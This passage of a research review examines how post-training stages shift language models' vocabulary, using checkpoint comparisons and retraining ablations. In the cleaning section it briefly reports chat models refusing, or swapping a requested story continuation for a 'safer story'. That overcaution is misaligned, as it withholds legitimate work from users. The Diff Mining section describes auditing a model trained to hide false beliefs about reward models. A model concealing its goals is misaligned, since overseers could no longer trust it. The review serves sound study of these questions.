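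Of the 814 words on the list, 813 were also more frequent than in the human baseline, so almost none of the increases merely corrected a shortfall. Juzek and Ward also collected 32 words that earlier studies had named as typical of language models, and found 28 of them on the Llama list. That overlap is impressive because much of the earlier work concerned ChatGPT, another company's model. But the 32 entries are forms of only 25 dictionary words, and "delve" alone accounts for four of them, so the 28 matches provide less independent evidence than 28 unrelated words would.

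The list still leaves out words that Base already overused, as an invented example with three words shows:

| Human (opm) | Base (opm) | Post-trained (opm) | On the list? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 40 | Yes | Post-training caused the overuse |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | No | The base model already overused the word |
| 40 | 2 | 40 | Yes | Post-training removed a shortfall |

To find words that the base model already overused, a researcher has to list all the words the post-trained model overuses relative to people, then check how often the base model uses them. *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026) combines human, base-model and post-trained text in one measure, the Triangulated Preference Shift, and provides data for six model families. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026)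 pairs this measure with a Lexical Alignment Score, which identifies overuse. Neither measure requires researchers to pick suspicious words by hand.

### "A testament to the" in AI Brown

Base and post-trained models also differ in their use of set phrases, and this holds for models from several companies. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, built a corpus of model output called AI Brown from BE21, a collection of 500 British English texts in many genres. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text and kept the remaining 1,500 or so for comparison. "A testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in AI Brown and never in BE21. "Testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in AI Brown, compared with 7 in BE21.

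BE21 has only about a million words, so a phrase that people use three times per million words could easily be missing from it. If people used "a testament to the" at that rate, models would still use it more than 50 times as often.

The phrase is rare or absent in the output of base models. AI Brown includes two base models, OpenAI's davinci-002 and the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. At a rate of 163 per million, the Llama model's output of about 451,000 words would contain about 74 uses, so the phrase's near-absence there is unlikely to be chance. The phrase is common in instruction-tuned models across companies.

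Llama 3.1 is the more informative of the two base models because its training data runs to December 2023 and could include a year of ChatGPT's output. The training data for davinci-002 ends in June 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If Llama's data did include ChatGPT's output, there was not enough of it to make the base model use the phrase often. AI Brown also includes the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 405B, so researchers can run the two-checkpoint comparison on a much larger model than Llama 3.2 3B.

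Broader measures of style show the same pattern. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), by the same three linguists, scored models on how closely their continuations matched the style of the human originals. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes a separate study with 500-word prompts, in which the Llama base models imitated human text better than their instruction-tuned versions did.

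### Reading probabilities instead of counting words

Counting requires a lot of generated text because any particular word is rare. With an open model, researchers can skip the generation and read the probability of a word directly at many points in existing text. Averaging over M contexts gives an expected rate:

expected rate (opm) = 1,000,000 × (1/M) × Σ p(word | context)

For the same number of contexts, averaging a word's probability is more precise than counting how often the model generates it, because the average avoids the noise of sampling words. A word with an average probability of one in two million would appear about once in two million generated words, and a count of one is a poor estimate. If the tokenizer splits a word, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of its pieces. For "delves" this might be p("del") × p("ves" after "del"). The same works for a phrase such as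 "a testament to the".

The two methods can give different results. Suppose a base model opens 10% of its abstracts with "This study" and follows it with "delves" 1% of the time. Its post-trained version opens 30% with "This study" and follows it with "delves" at the same rate. The count of "delves" triples from 10 to 30 per 10,000 abstracts, but its probability after "This study" hasn't changed, so the whole increase comes from the more frequent opening. Probabilities measured on human text would miss this increase because human text doesn't contain the contexts that only the model creates.

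### Why the Llama 2 test cannot isolate a word

Juzek and Ward's earlier Llama 2 test also uses probabilities, but it averages them over whole abstracts as per-word entropy, which is lower for more predictable text. They repeated the test with two newer Llama models.

| Model | Human abstracts, base → chat | ChatGPT-3.5 abstracts, base → chat | Extra fall on ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.616 → 1.051 | 1.633 → 0.886 | 0.182 |
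| Llama 3 8B | 1.862 → 1.174 | 1.928 → 1.165 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.854 → 1.731 | 1.838 → 1.653 | 0.062 |

In all three cases, post-training increased the predictability of ChatGPT's abstracts more than that of human abstracts. The extra increase was much smaller in the newer models. For Llama 3.1, ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly more predictable than human ones even under the base model.

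The overused words can explain only a small part of the extra fall. The 21 focal words make up about 1,100 of every million words in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts, or 0.11%. Even if post-training had removed 20 bits of surprise at each of them, roughly the difference between a one-in-a-million word and a certain one, the average would have fallen by only 0.0011 × 20, or 0.022. That is about an eighth of the 0.182 for Llama 2. Most of the extra fall must come from the rest of the text, such as its sentence structure or the order of its information.

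The test is therefore good evidence that post-training moved Llama towards ChatGPT's general way of writing, but very weak evidence about "delves". A word-level test would compare the probability each model gives "delves" wherever it occurs, and do the same for a plainer alternative such as "explores".

### Searching the whole vocabulary with Diff Mining

Reading the probability of a word only works if the researcher already suspects that word. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, search the entire vocabulary instead. Their method uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token before software converts them into probabilities. For a token v in a context x, they calculate

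Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ(x) in the fine-tuned model − ℓᵛ(x) in the base model

A positive value means fine-tuning raised the token's score. Within one context, ranking tokens by this difference gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio of their fine-tuned probability to their base probability, because converting a model's scores to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount.

By default, the method uses the first 30 token positions in each of 1,000 samples of ordinary web text, which gives 30,000 contexts. It picks the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in each context, then counts how often each token was picked. Like document frequency, this count favours tokens that rise in many contexts over tokens that rise by a large amount in a few.

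Kocher and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. On ordinary web text, "chocolate" was among the 100 most boosted tokens in 12.5% of contexts, and the top-ranked tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

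Counting words in generated text would probably have missed this. If a token's logit rises by 3 and the other logits hardly change, its probability grows about twentyfold. A word that goes from one in ten million to one in 500,000 will still almost never appear in a small sample, but the change in its logit is easy to see.

A Llama 70B model fine-tuned on the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, gives the result closest to ordinary word choice. Its most boosted tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright". The method can also detect unexpected changes in style. In a model trained to conceal the word "smile", the top tokens included "photographs" and "selfies", but also "you" and "it" joined to a preceding em dash.

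Diff Mining measures how widely fine-tuning boosted a token, not how often the model uses it. A token can rank near the top and still be so improbable that readers never see it. The lists also contain fragments such as "ATERIAL", which a researcher has to match to whole words. The method is therefore better for finding candidates than for measuring overuse, which requires counting the candidates in generated text.

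A related technique, logit diff amplification, generates text from one of the models while exaggerating the difference between the two, so that rare changes become visible. Kocher and colleagues point out that amplifying enough to bring out an improbable token may also make the text incoherent.

The reference text affects what Diff Mining finds. One of the 52 beliefs concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and tokens for colours ranked at the top only when the reference text was multilingual. A study of scientific vocabulary should therefore use abstracts. The method also requires the logits of both models and, in its current form, a shared tokenizer, which rules out most commercial assistants. Most of the models in these tests had learned a few narrow things, whereas post-training a base model into an assistant changes many things at once. One version of the method addresses this by grouping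 tokens that rise in the same contexts. On a model fine-tuned on both cake baking and Python comments, it largely separated the two topics.

### Matching the prompts

A base model treats an instruction as the start of a document to continue, not as a request. Juzek and Ward gave both Llama versions the words "Continue the following academic article". The base version might finish the abstract and go on to a list of references, which would lower its rate for words typical of abstracts.

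This problem is too small to explain the largest increases. If half of Base's output were something other than abstract prose, its true rates in abstracts would be twice the measured ones. This would explain the 29-fold increase in "underscore" only if about 97% of the output were something else. The problem could much more easily explain small increases, such as the 2% rise in "of".

Milička and colleagues gave their base models only the human text. The chat models also received a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, which asked them to continue in the same style for at least five thousand words. Without it, the chat models tended to analyse or summarize the text. Researchers therefore have to choose between giving both models the same prompt, which the models treat as different tasks, and varying the prompt so that both perform the same task.

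Chat templates create a similar problem. Developers usually train assistants on conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. If researchers include these markers, the post-trained model sees a context that the base model doesn't. Without the markers, the post-trained model is in an unfamiliar situation and may show its usual habits less strongly. Running the comparison both ways would show how much the markers affect the results.

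In the study of 34 languages, Juzek measured the effect of a similar change by removing the system prompt from GPT-4.1-mini. The new ranking of overused English words had a correlation of 0.90 with the original, compared with about 0.99 between two runs with the same prompt and different random seeds. The correlation between the rankings for GPT and Google's Gemini was only 0.46. Changing the prompt therefore affects the list, but much less than switching to another company's model.

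Matched prompts still leave topic words such as "radar" on the list. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) has a useful control for this, although it studies sentence structure. It compares each response with the preceding turn and with an unrelated turn. Instruction-tuned models shared more structures with the preceding turn than people did, but the part of the overlap that depended on that particular turn was no larger than it was for people. The same control applied to words would separate repeated topic words from general preferences.

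### Cleaning with another model

GPT-4o had to return the whole text of each cleaned continuation, so it could have changed some words, perhaps to ones it tends to overuse. This risk is limited because GPT-4o also cleaned Base's continuations, which have low rates of the words being studied. "Nuanced" appears in them only about once, so GPT-4o can't have inserted it often unless it edited Instruct's text much more heavily. Researchers could check this by having GPT-4o clean the human second halves and counting the words before and after.

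Later studies avoid the problem. For the 34 languages, Juzek replaced GPT-4o with a fixed script that applied the same rules to the model's continuations and the human ones. The script normalized spaces and quotation marks and removed material such as code and excessive repetition. Milička and colleagues removed introductory remarks and refusals from one version of AI Brown, but published the raw output so others can check what the cleaning changed. If a model replaced the requested continuation with a safer story, they kept the story because they regard these substitutions as an effect of post-training.

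### Several kinds of training in one comparison

The most serious limitation is that the step from Base to Instruct combines several kinds of training. For Llama 3.2, these include instruction tuning (a form of SFT), DPO, tool-use training and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause of the new vocabulary, because none of the other differences is known to cause overuse. They cite their own supplementary material to support this claim about instruction tuning.

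Milička and colleagues found the same kind of contrast but suggest that "a testament to the" spread from one company's model to another's through model-written examples used for instruction tuning. Under either explanation, the phrase would be rare in base models and common in assistants, so we can't tell which is right by comparing two checkpoints.

The total increase in a word's frequency doesn't show how much each post-training stage contributed. "Nuanced" rose 84-fold, or about 6.4 doublings. Either SFT or preference optimization could have contributed all 6.4, or SFT could have contributed 8 and preference optimization −1.6, meaning the preference stage made the word rarer. Juzek and Ward also report an experiment in which raters slightly preferred texts with more of the words on the Llama list. That makes an effect of preference training more likely, but it doesn't show that SFT had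 no effect.

The Triangulated Preference Shift has the same limitation, despite its name. Human text helps identify which changes are overuse, but the measure still compares a base model with a version that has usually been through both SFT and preference training.

Some developers also include instruction data before the base model is finished, as the Olmo 3 team did in midtraining. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* describes davinci-002 as the last of the models it studies to be trained without synthetic data from earlier language models. If a newer base model has already learned some of an assistant's vocabulary, the comparison will underestimate the effect of assistant-style training. Comparing checkpoints from before and after midtraining would measure the effect of that stage separately. Similarly, a checkpoint saved between SFT and preference optimization would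 separate the effects of those two stages, which the comparison adds together.

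## Following a word through successive post-training stages

Some developers release a checkpoint after every post-training stage. Researchers can give all the checkpoints the same prompts, measure how often a word appears in each set of answers, and compare each rate with the one before it. This gives a separate number of doublings for each stage.

### What open pipelines release

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists suitable checkpoints for seven OLMo and Tülu 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model has checkpoints from after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining corpus Meta has not released, but its post-training data is public. Olmo 3's developers also released its pretraining data and the checkpoints from pretraining and midtraining.

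Olmo 3 splits into three branches after the base model. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct's SFT stage from the Think SFT checkpoint because this improved Instruct's benchmark scores. Comparing Instruct after SFT with the base model therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of fine-tuning, the first on about 2.3 million reasoning examples and the second on 2.15 million examples without reasoning. To isolate the second round, researchers have to use the Think SFT checkpoint as the baseline.

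Public training data also shows which models' vocabulary a stage could pass on. For the Instruct examples, Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1. In many of the DPO pairs, the preferred answer comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. A word that rises at SFT could therefore be one that GPT-4.1 uses often, and a word that rises at DPO could be one that the larger Qwen model uses more than the smaller one.

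### "Wait" in Olmo 3

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they recheck a step, and many researchers attribute the habit to reinforcement learning. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training of Olmo 3. They tested the checkpoints on questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and counted "wait" in all its spellings. The table shows the rates for the 7B model.

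| Training step | Before (per 1,000 tokens) | After (per 1,000 tokens) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 0.04 | 4.03 | +6.7 |
| Training on long documents | 4.03 | 4.94 | +0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning after SFT and DPO (Think) | 3.86 | 4.52 | +0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model (RL-Zero) | 5.07 | 12.68 | +1.3 |

Most of the increase came at midtraining, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. SFT barely changed the rate (5.1 to 4.8). A researcher who compared only the base model with the finished Think model would have found almost no change and missed the increase at midtraining.

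Before midtraining, the model solved only 0.1% of the problems, so part of the increase could come from learning to write a solution at all. Results from other models weaken this explanation. Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning to base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces adopted it. These comparisons are observational, since the models also differ in other ways, but they suggest that the word came from the training text.

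Reinforcement learning can raise or lower a word's rate, depending on the recipe. Starting from the same Olmo 3 base model, the developers' recipe raised the rate of "wait" to 1.58 times its starting value after 400 steps, while Kou and colleagues' own recipe lowered it to 0.81 times. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens, but after 400 steps of reinforcement learning it did not write it once in three million tokens.

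The measured increase also depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.6, the base model wrote "wait" 5.1 times per 1,000 tokens and the final RL-Zero model 76.5 times, an increase of 3.9 doublings, compared with 1.3 at a temperature of 1. Many of the final model's answers also ran until they reached the length limit, and one repetitive answer can contain the word hundreds of times. The share of answers that contain the word would be a useful check, because it counts each answer only once.

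A change in punctuation can hide a change in how often a model uses a word. During RL-Zero training, the total rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens, while the share of occurrences followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. Counting only "wait," would have shown a rise from about 4.4 to 4.7, missing nearly all of the increase.

"Wait" may not be typical of overused words. The reward in these runs depended on the final answer, and "wait" has a function in solving a problem, while "delve" probably doesn't.

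### Answers to one-word prompts, stage by stage

*The One-Word Census* took its 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to open checkpoints and collected 20 answers to each. It then measured how conventional the answers were, using the pooled answers of its 105 models as the standard:

surprisal = average of −log₂(answer's share of the pooled answers)

Scores are in bits. An answer that makes up half of the pool scores 1 bit and one that makes up a quarter scores 2, so a lower score means a more conventional answer.

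| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

For OLMo 3.1 32B, a typical answer (by geometric mean) made up about 1.7% of the pool at the base stage, 18% after SFT and 23% at the end. SFT accounts for 3.44 bits of the 3.73-bit increase. SFT was also the largest step in the other two pipelines, although Tülu 3 became slightly less conventional after it.

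Scores can be compared safely only within a pipeline. For example, the final version of another model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, scored 3.57 bits when run locally at reduced numerical precision and 1.90 bits when run by a commercial provider.

A single word can follow a different path from the average. When the prompt was "Pick a word", OLMo 3.1 32B answered "serendipity", the favourite of the 105 models, at these rates:

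| Stage | "Serendipity" |
|---|---|
| Base | 0 of 199 answers |
| SFT | 27 of 198 answers (14%) |
| DPO | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2% |

DPO and reinforcement learning made the model's answers slightly more conventional overall, but they made its use of this very conventional answer rarer.

The samples are large enough to show that "serendipity" rose at SFT. Zero in 199 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, still far below the 14% after SFT. The samples from the other two pipelines, where the word never appeared in 50 answers at any stage, are too small to show much. A model that answers "serendipity" 2% of the time would have about a 36% chance of never giving it in 50 answers.

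In the census, "serendipity" appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, or about one in 5,400. As with a pretraining corpus, the context matters more than the overall count. Some of the examples show an assistant using software tools, including an invented tool that returns random words. That tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. A request for a random word is close to "Pick a word", so these examples could have had a disproportionate effect.

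This link is only a correlation, as stated in the census, and it has two other weaknesses. The assistant reads the tool's replies but doesn't write them, so they may not be among the tokens it learned to produce. The figure of 2.15 million also matches the size of the Instruct data alone, so it doesn't cover the earlier reasoning examples used to train the Think SFT model. Instruct starts from that model, so "serendipity" could have come from those examples.

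### Learning to answer versus learning a preference

Some of the large jump at SFT comes from the models learning to answer at all. To separate this from a change in preference, the census measured the models' probabilities directly. For each category, it checked which of the panel's top answers (about six) the model assigned the highest probability.

The base models already ranked the panel's favourite first in 56–68% of the 96 categories, compared with 17% by chance. OLMo 3.1 32B did so in 68% of categories both before and after SFT, but its preference grew stronger, with the favourite's average share of the probability given to the six candidates rising from 0.44 to 0.58.

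These figures allow a rough split of the SFT step. The panel's favourite made up 23% of the base model's answers and 54% of those after SFT. This share can be written as a product:

favourite's share = share of answers among the six candidates × favourite's share within the six

- Base: 0.23 ≈ 0.52 × 0.44
- SFT: 0.54 ≈ 0.93 × 0.58

The first factor, giving one of the usual answers at all, rose by about 0.8 doublings, and the second, preference for the favourite, rose by 0.4. They would then account for about two thirds and one third of the increase. The estimate is crude because it multiplies averages and the census used different prompt formats for the base and fine-tuned models. It does show that not all of the increase from base to SFT should count as a new preference for particular words.

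"Serendipity" doesn't fit this pattern well, because the base model never produced it. An average over 96 categories can show that SFT mostly strengthened existing preferences even if a few answers rose from almost nothing.

The wording of the prompt changes how conventional a base model appears. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete metaphors with differently worded prompts. After a plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, from a rubber band to a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before that opening, 87% of its completions compared time to a river. With the same addition, 85% of Olmo 3 7B's completions compared time to a thief.

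Fortier and colleagues also gave the models three example metaphors. This made the output more uniform, but examples about nature shifted the models towards images such as mist, seeds and fog. When a study uses example texts to get a base model to do a task, the examples can therefore introduce the vocabulary the study is meant to measure.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that models learn these preferences in pretraining and that post-training reveals and strengthens them. The results support the claim that the base model already has the preferences, but they don't show that the preferences come from ordinary human text, because a base model such as Olmo 3 has already seen assistant-style answers in midtraining, where it picked up "wait".

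### Output diversity by stage

Other studies use the same kinds of checkpoints to measure how varied a model's answers are, or how similar two models' answers are, but not how often a given word appears. A word like "underscore" can appear in all of sixteen answers with different ideas and in none of sixteen near-copies of one answer. These studies show when post-training narrows a model's output, which is at most indirect evidence about overused words.

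*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared the branches of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt. The main measure of diversity was the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

| Stage | Think (% of base diversity) | Instruct (% of base diversity) |
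|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38 | 62 |
| DPO | 34 | 39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 38 | 34 |

RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO, kept 93%.

Think loses diversity mainly at SFT, while Instruct loses it mainly at DPO. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model, at 38, and raised diversity by 24 points to 62. DPO then lowered it by 23 points to 39. The larger drop from 100 to 62 therefore did not happen during Instruct's own SFT stage.

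The study attributes the difference mainly to the data. The Think examples came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whereas the Instruct examples came from more varied sources. DPO also had little left to remove from Think. This is plausible, but the two branches also had different starting points, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point.

On story prompts, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but its lexical diversity, based on the number of distinct word sequences, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A model can thus tell much the same story each time in more varied words. A researcher who inferred the change in vocabulary from semantic diversity would get its direction wrong.

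Fortier and colleagues studied Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 with 100 open-ended questions and 50 answers to each. Answers from the same model were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning made them only a little more similar. The questions with the most uniform answers at one stage were largely the same ones at the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) compared models from the same two families with each other and found a larger effect of DPO. The average embedding distance between their answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Their wording also overlapped more after preference optimization. Word overlap is a closer measure of vocabulary than embedding distance, but it doesn't identify the shared words. The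 models became less alike, however, in their use of headers and in how they opened and closed an answer.

### Nucleation and settling

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, compare post-training to the crystallization of a liquid. A crystal starts to form around a small seed (nucleation), then its structure shifts slightly but keeps its basic form (settling). They propose that SFT fixes a model on one pattern of choices that the base model could already produce, and that later stages concentrate probability on the main options in that pattern.

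They tested this with 15 random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or the roll of a die. OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B completed 100 different openings, including "Just a guess, but:" and "According to my calculations, the number is". For each opening, they collected 2,000 valid answers and calculated how often each option appeared.

The base models' preferences varied widely with the opening, which could shift the favourite from 7 to 1. After SFT, nearly all the openings gave the same distribution. Samanta and colleagues identified the base-model distribution closest to this new one, which they called the seed. Its main options are the smallest set of answers that covers 90% of its probability. By the end of post-training, the share of answers in that set had grown to about 1.43 times its base level for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tülu 3.

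The evidence for settling is stronger than the evidence that SFT selected a seed. The researchers chose the seed because it resembled the result of SFT, and the closest of 100 candidates is likely to be fairly similar by chance. They chose it without looking at the DPO and reinforcement learning results, so the further concentration at those stages is a fairer test.

Word choice in prose may not follow the pattern seen with die rolls. The pattern was less clear for integers from 1 to 500, where probability did not concentrate on the seed's main options. For colour names and one-word metaphors, Samanta and colleagues could not find the seed among their openings, so they used the average distribution after SFT instead. They found that later stages still concentrated probability on that distribution's main options. They leave open whether the full account holds for open-ended writing, where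 "delve" and "underscore" occur.

### Why the studies rank the stages differently

Fortier and colleagues measured how much a model repeats itself, while Qiu and colleagues measured how much two models resemble each other, which explains their apparent disagreement about DPO. Suppose that after SFT one model nearly always compares time to a river and another nearly always compares it to a thief. If DPO makes the second model switch to the river, each model still repeats itself as much as before, but the two have become much more alike.

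The two studies also can't show how large the SFT effect was. Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their stage comparison, and Qiu and colleagues included them only as a reference, because base models need different prompts. High similarity after SFT shows that DPO didn't create it, but it could have come from either SFT or the base model. The census and the study of the Olmo 3 branches do measure the change from the base model, but their figures include some of the effect of learning to answer.

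The task can change the ranking within a single model. Reinforcement learning removed 5% of base diversity from Instruct on average over the 15 tasks, but 37% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers favours the most reliable way of solving such a problem. A request for a story has no single correct answer, so a result from mathematics is weak evidence about the vocabulary of fiction.

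None of these studies counts "underscore" or "delve" in the genres where models overuse them, so their results can't show how many times the frequency of such a word doubles at each stage.

### Why a rise at one stage does not identify its cause

Accurate counts for every checkpoint would show when a word became more frequent but not why, because each stage changes several things at once, including the training examples, the objective, the learning rate and often the prompt format. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which compares OLMo 2 checkpoints, describes such comparisons as observational and says they do not isolate the effect of one training objective.

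A word can become more frequent after SFT without being common in the SFT answers. If fine-tuning teaches a model to write in a formal, explanatory style, the model may use more of the words it associated with that style in pretraining. It could then use "underscore" more often even if no example contained the word. A word that is common in the examples could also show no increase, because the base model already used it just as often.

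A stage's effect can also depend on the stages before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this problem for models' values by comparing five training paths instead of one:

- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then reinforcement learning
- SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning
- SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO

In most comparisons, the earlier stages used balanced data so that the model showed little preference before the final stage. The same design would work for a word, but a released pipeline contains only one of the training paths being compared.

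Each released pipeline also usually has only one training run. Generating more answers gives a more precise rate for that checkpoint, but not for the training recipe. Kou and colleagues note that their error margins cover only the sampling of answers. If the developers repeated SFT with the examples in a different order, the rate of "serendipity" might be 5% or 25% instead of 14%, and the public checkpoints can't show which is typical.

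Finding the cause requires changing the suspected data and training again. For "serendipity", the census proposes fine-tuning an open base model twice, once with the synthetic examples that contain the word and once without them. If the word's frequency rose equally in both runs, those examples could not have caused the increase.

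## What fine-tuning examples can and cannot teach a model to say

Retraining a model with and without a set of examples, while keeping every other setting fixed, gives stronger evidence about their effect than comparing released checkpoints. If a phrase is more frequent in the run with the examples, and the difference is larger than the variation between repeats of the same run, the examples caused the increase.

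Researchers can remove fine-tuning examples to test whether a habit depends on them, although a habit with two sources can survive the removal of either one. They can also add examples to test whether these are enough to produce a habit the model didn't have before.

### "I hope it is correct"

Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to math problems with "I hope it is correct". In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced this phrase to part of the model's SFT data, then retrained the model on altered versions of that data.

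They did the tracing with TURF, a tool they built to find out which feature of a prompt sets off an unwanted answer. In preparation, a language model describes every training prompt in ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and every training answer in ten more. The tool sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups with similar meanings. It then takes an unwanted answer and works in four steps:

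1. One model describes the answer in ten phrases without knowing what is wrong with it. A second model picks the three phrases that best account for the problem.
2. For each of these phrases, the tool retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
3. It looks up the prompts that belong to those answers and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs among them.
4. It reports the feature of the original prompt whose group has the highest count.

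The tool linked "I hope it is correct" to prompts that contain two related mathematics problems, labelled "Role A" and "Role B". The phrase follows such two-part problems in more than 100,000 of Tülu 3's SFT examples. When a prompt has parts numbered "1." and "2.", the answer contains the phrase 93% of the time.

*Tulu 3* (2024) explains where the phrase came from. The model's developers had GPT-4o write about 150,000 hard mathematics problems and their solutions, and told it to finish each solution with the final answer and the words "I hope it is correct". They also limited each problem to two sub-problems, which may explain why so many have exactly two parts. The phrase therefore came from a template that a person wrote, not from a habit of GPT-4o's, and Tülu 3 learned it from the resulting solutions.

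TURF only finds correlations. It doesn't adjust its counts for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a feature could rank first just because it is very common. Murray and colleagues tested the link by training a grid of models, varying the number of original two-part examples along one axis and the number of examples from which they had deleted the phrase along the other.

When the SFT data never contained the phrase, the model never wrote it. Adding examples with or without the phrase changed how often the model used it. Murray and colleagues conclude that the model learns a probability of including the phrase. For instance, if 3,000 of 4,000 otherwise identical examples ended with it, such a model should write it after about 75% of similar problems.

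The complete absence of the phrase is strong evidence that the SFT examples caused the habit. Murray and colleagues also take it as proof that the phrase is not a product of pretraining. The absence shows only that pretraining was not enough on its own, and the base model could still have made the phrase easier to learn.

These experiments cover only SFT, but the finished Tülu 3 also went through DPO and reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues tracked three other habits from SFT through those stages, including very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The habits grew stronger or weaker with no clear pattern, but none disappeared.

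A second set of runs shows that a habit can also depend on examples that don't contain its wording. About 250 SFT examples correct a false claim about an invention, such as "James Watt did not invent the airplane". Tülu 3 overlearned the pattern and also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Using fewer of these examples reduced the false denials, as did adding examples that confirm true inventions. The 250 corrections belong to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to contradict users, and leaving out the whole dataset also lowered the background rate of denials. Finding and deleting a phrase in the data may therefore remove only part of the cause.

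### Adding metaphors to a small dataset

Fortier and colleagues added examples instead of removing them, to try to explain why a model's answers to open-ended questions are already so alike after SFT. The table shows the average cosine similarity between answers to the same question, where 1 means all the answers have the same embedding.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
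| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

DPO raised the similarity by about 0.03 for the Olmo models and 0.09 for the Tülu models.

To test whether SFT created the similarity or only revealed it, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small collection of prompts with carefully chosen answers. LIMA contains no requests for metaphors, so they added 30 examples in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of these covered the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used an image that might influence the results. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each test topic.

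For most topics, the model used one image clearly more often than others, although no fine-tuning example had shown it that comparison. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its images for hope were more varied. With a different sentence form, "Like [image], [topic] is", the model produced similar images but repeated the most common ones less often.

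Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic and trained again. The prompt in the new example was identical to the one in the test. They ran this experiment with four kinds of image:

- **The favourite image:** it appeared in 48–92% of the new metaphors, depending on the topic.
- **The second most common image:** the effect was generally smaller.
- **The sixth most common image:** it appeared in only 1–12% of the metaphors.
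- **A food image the model had never produced:** "Time is a sandwich", "Nostalgia is a cupcake" and the other food metaphors did not take hold.

These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fortier and colleagues repeated two of the conditions with all the weights trainable, in case LoRA had limited what the model could learn. The table gives the share of metaphors that used the most common image.

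| Topic and image | No metaphor added | Same image added | Food image added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

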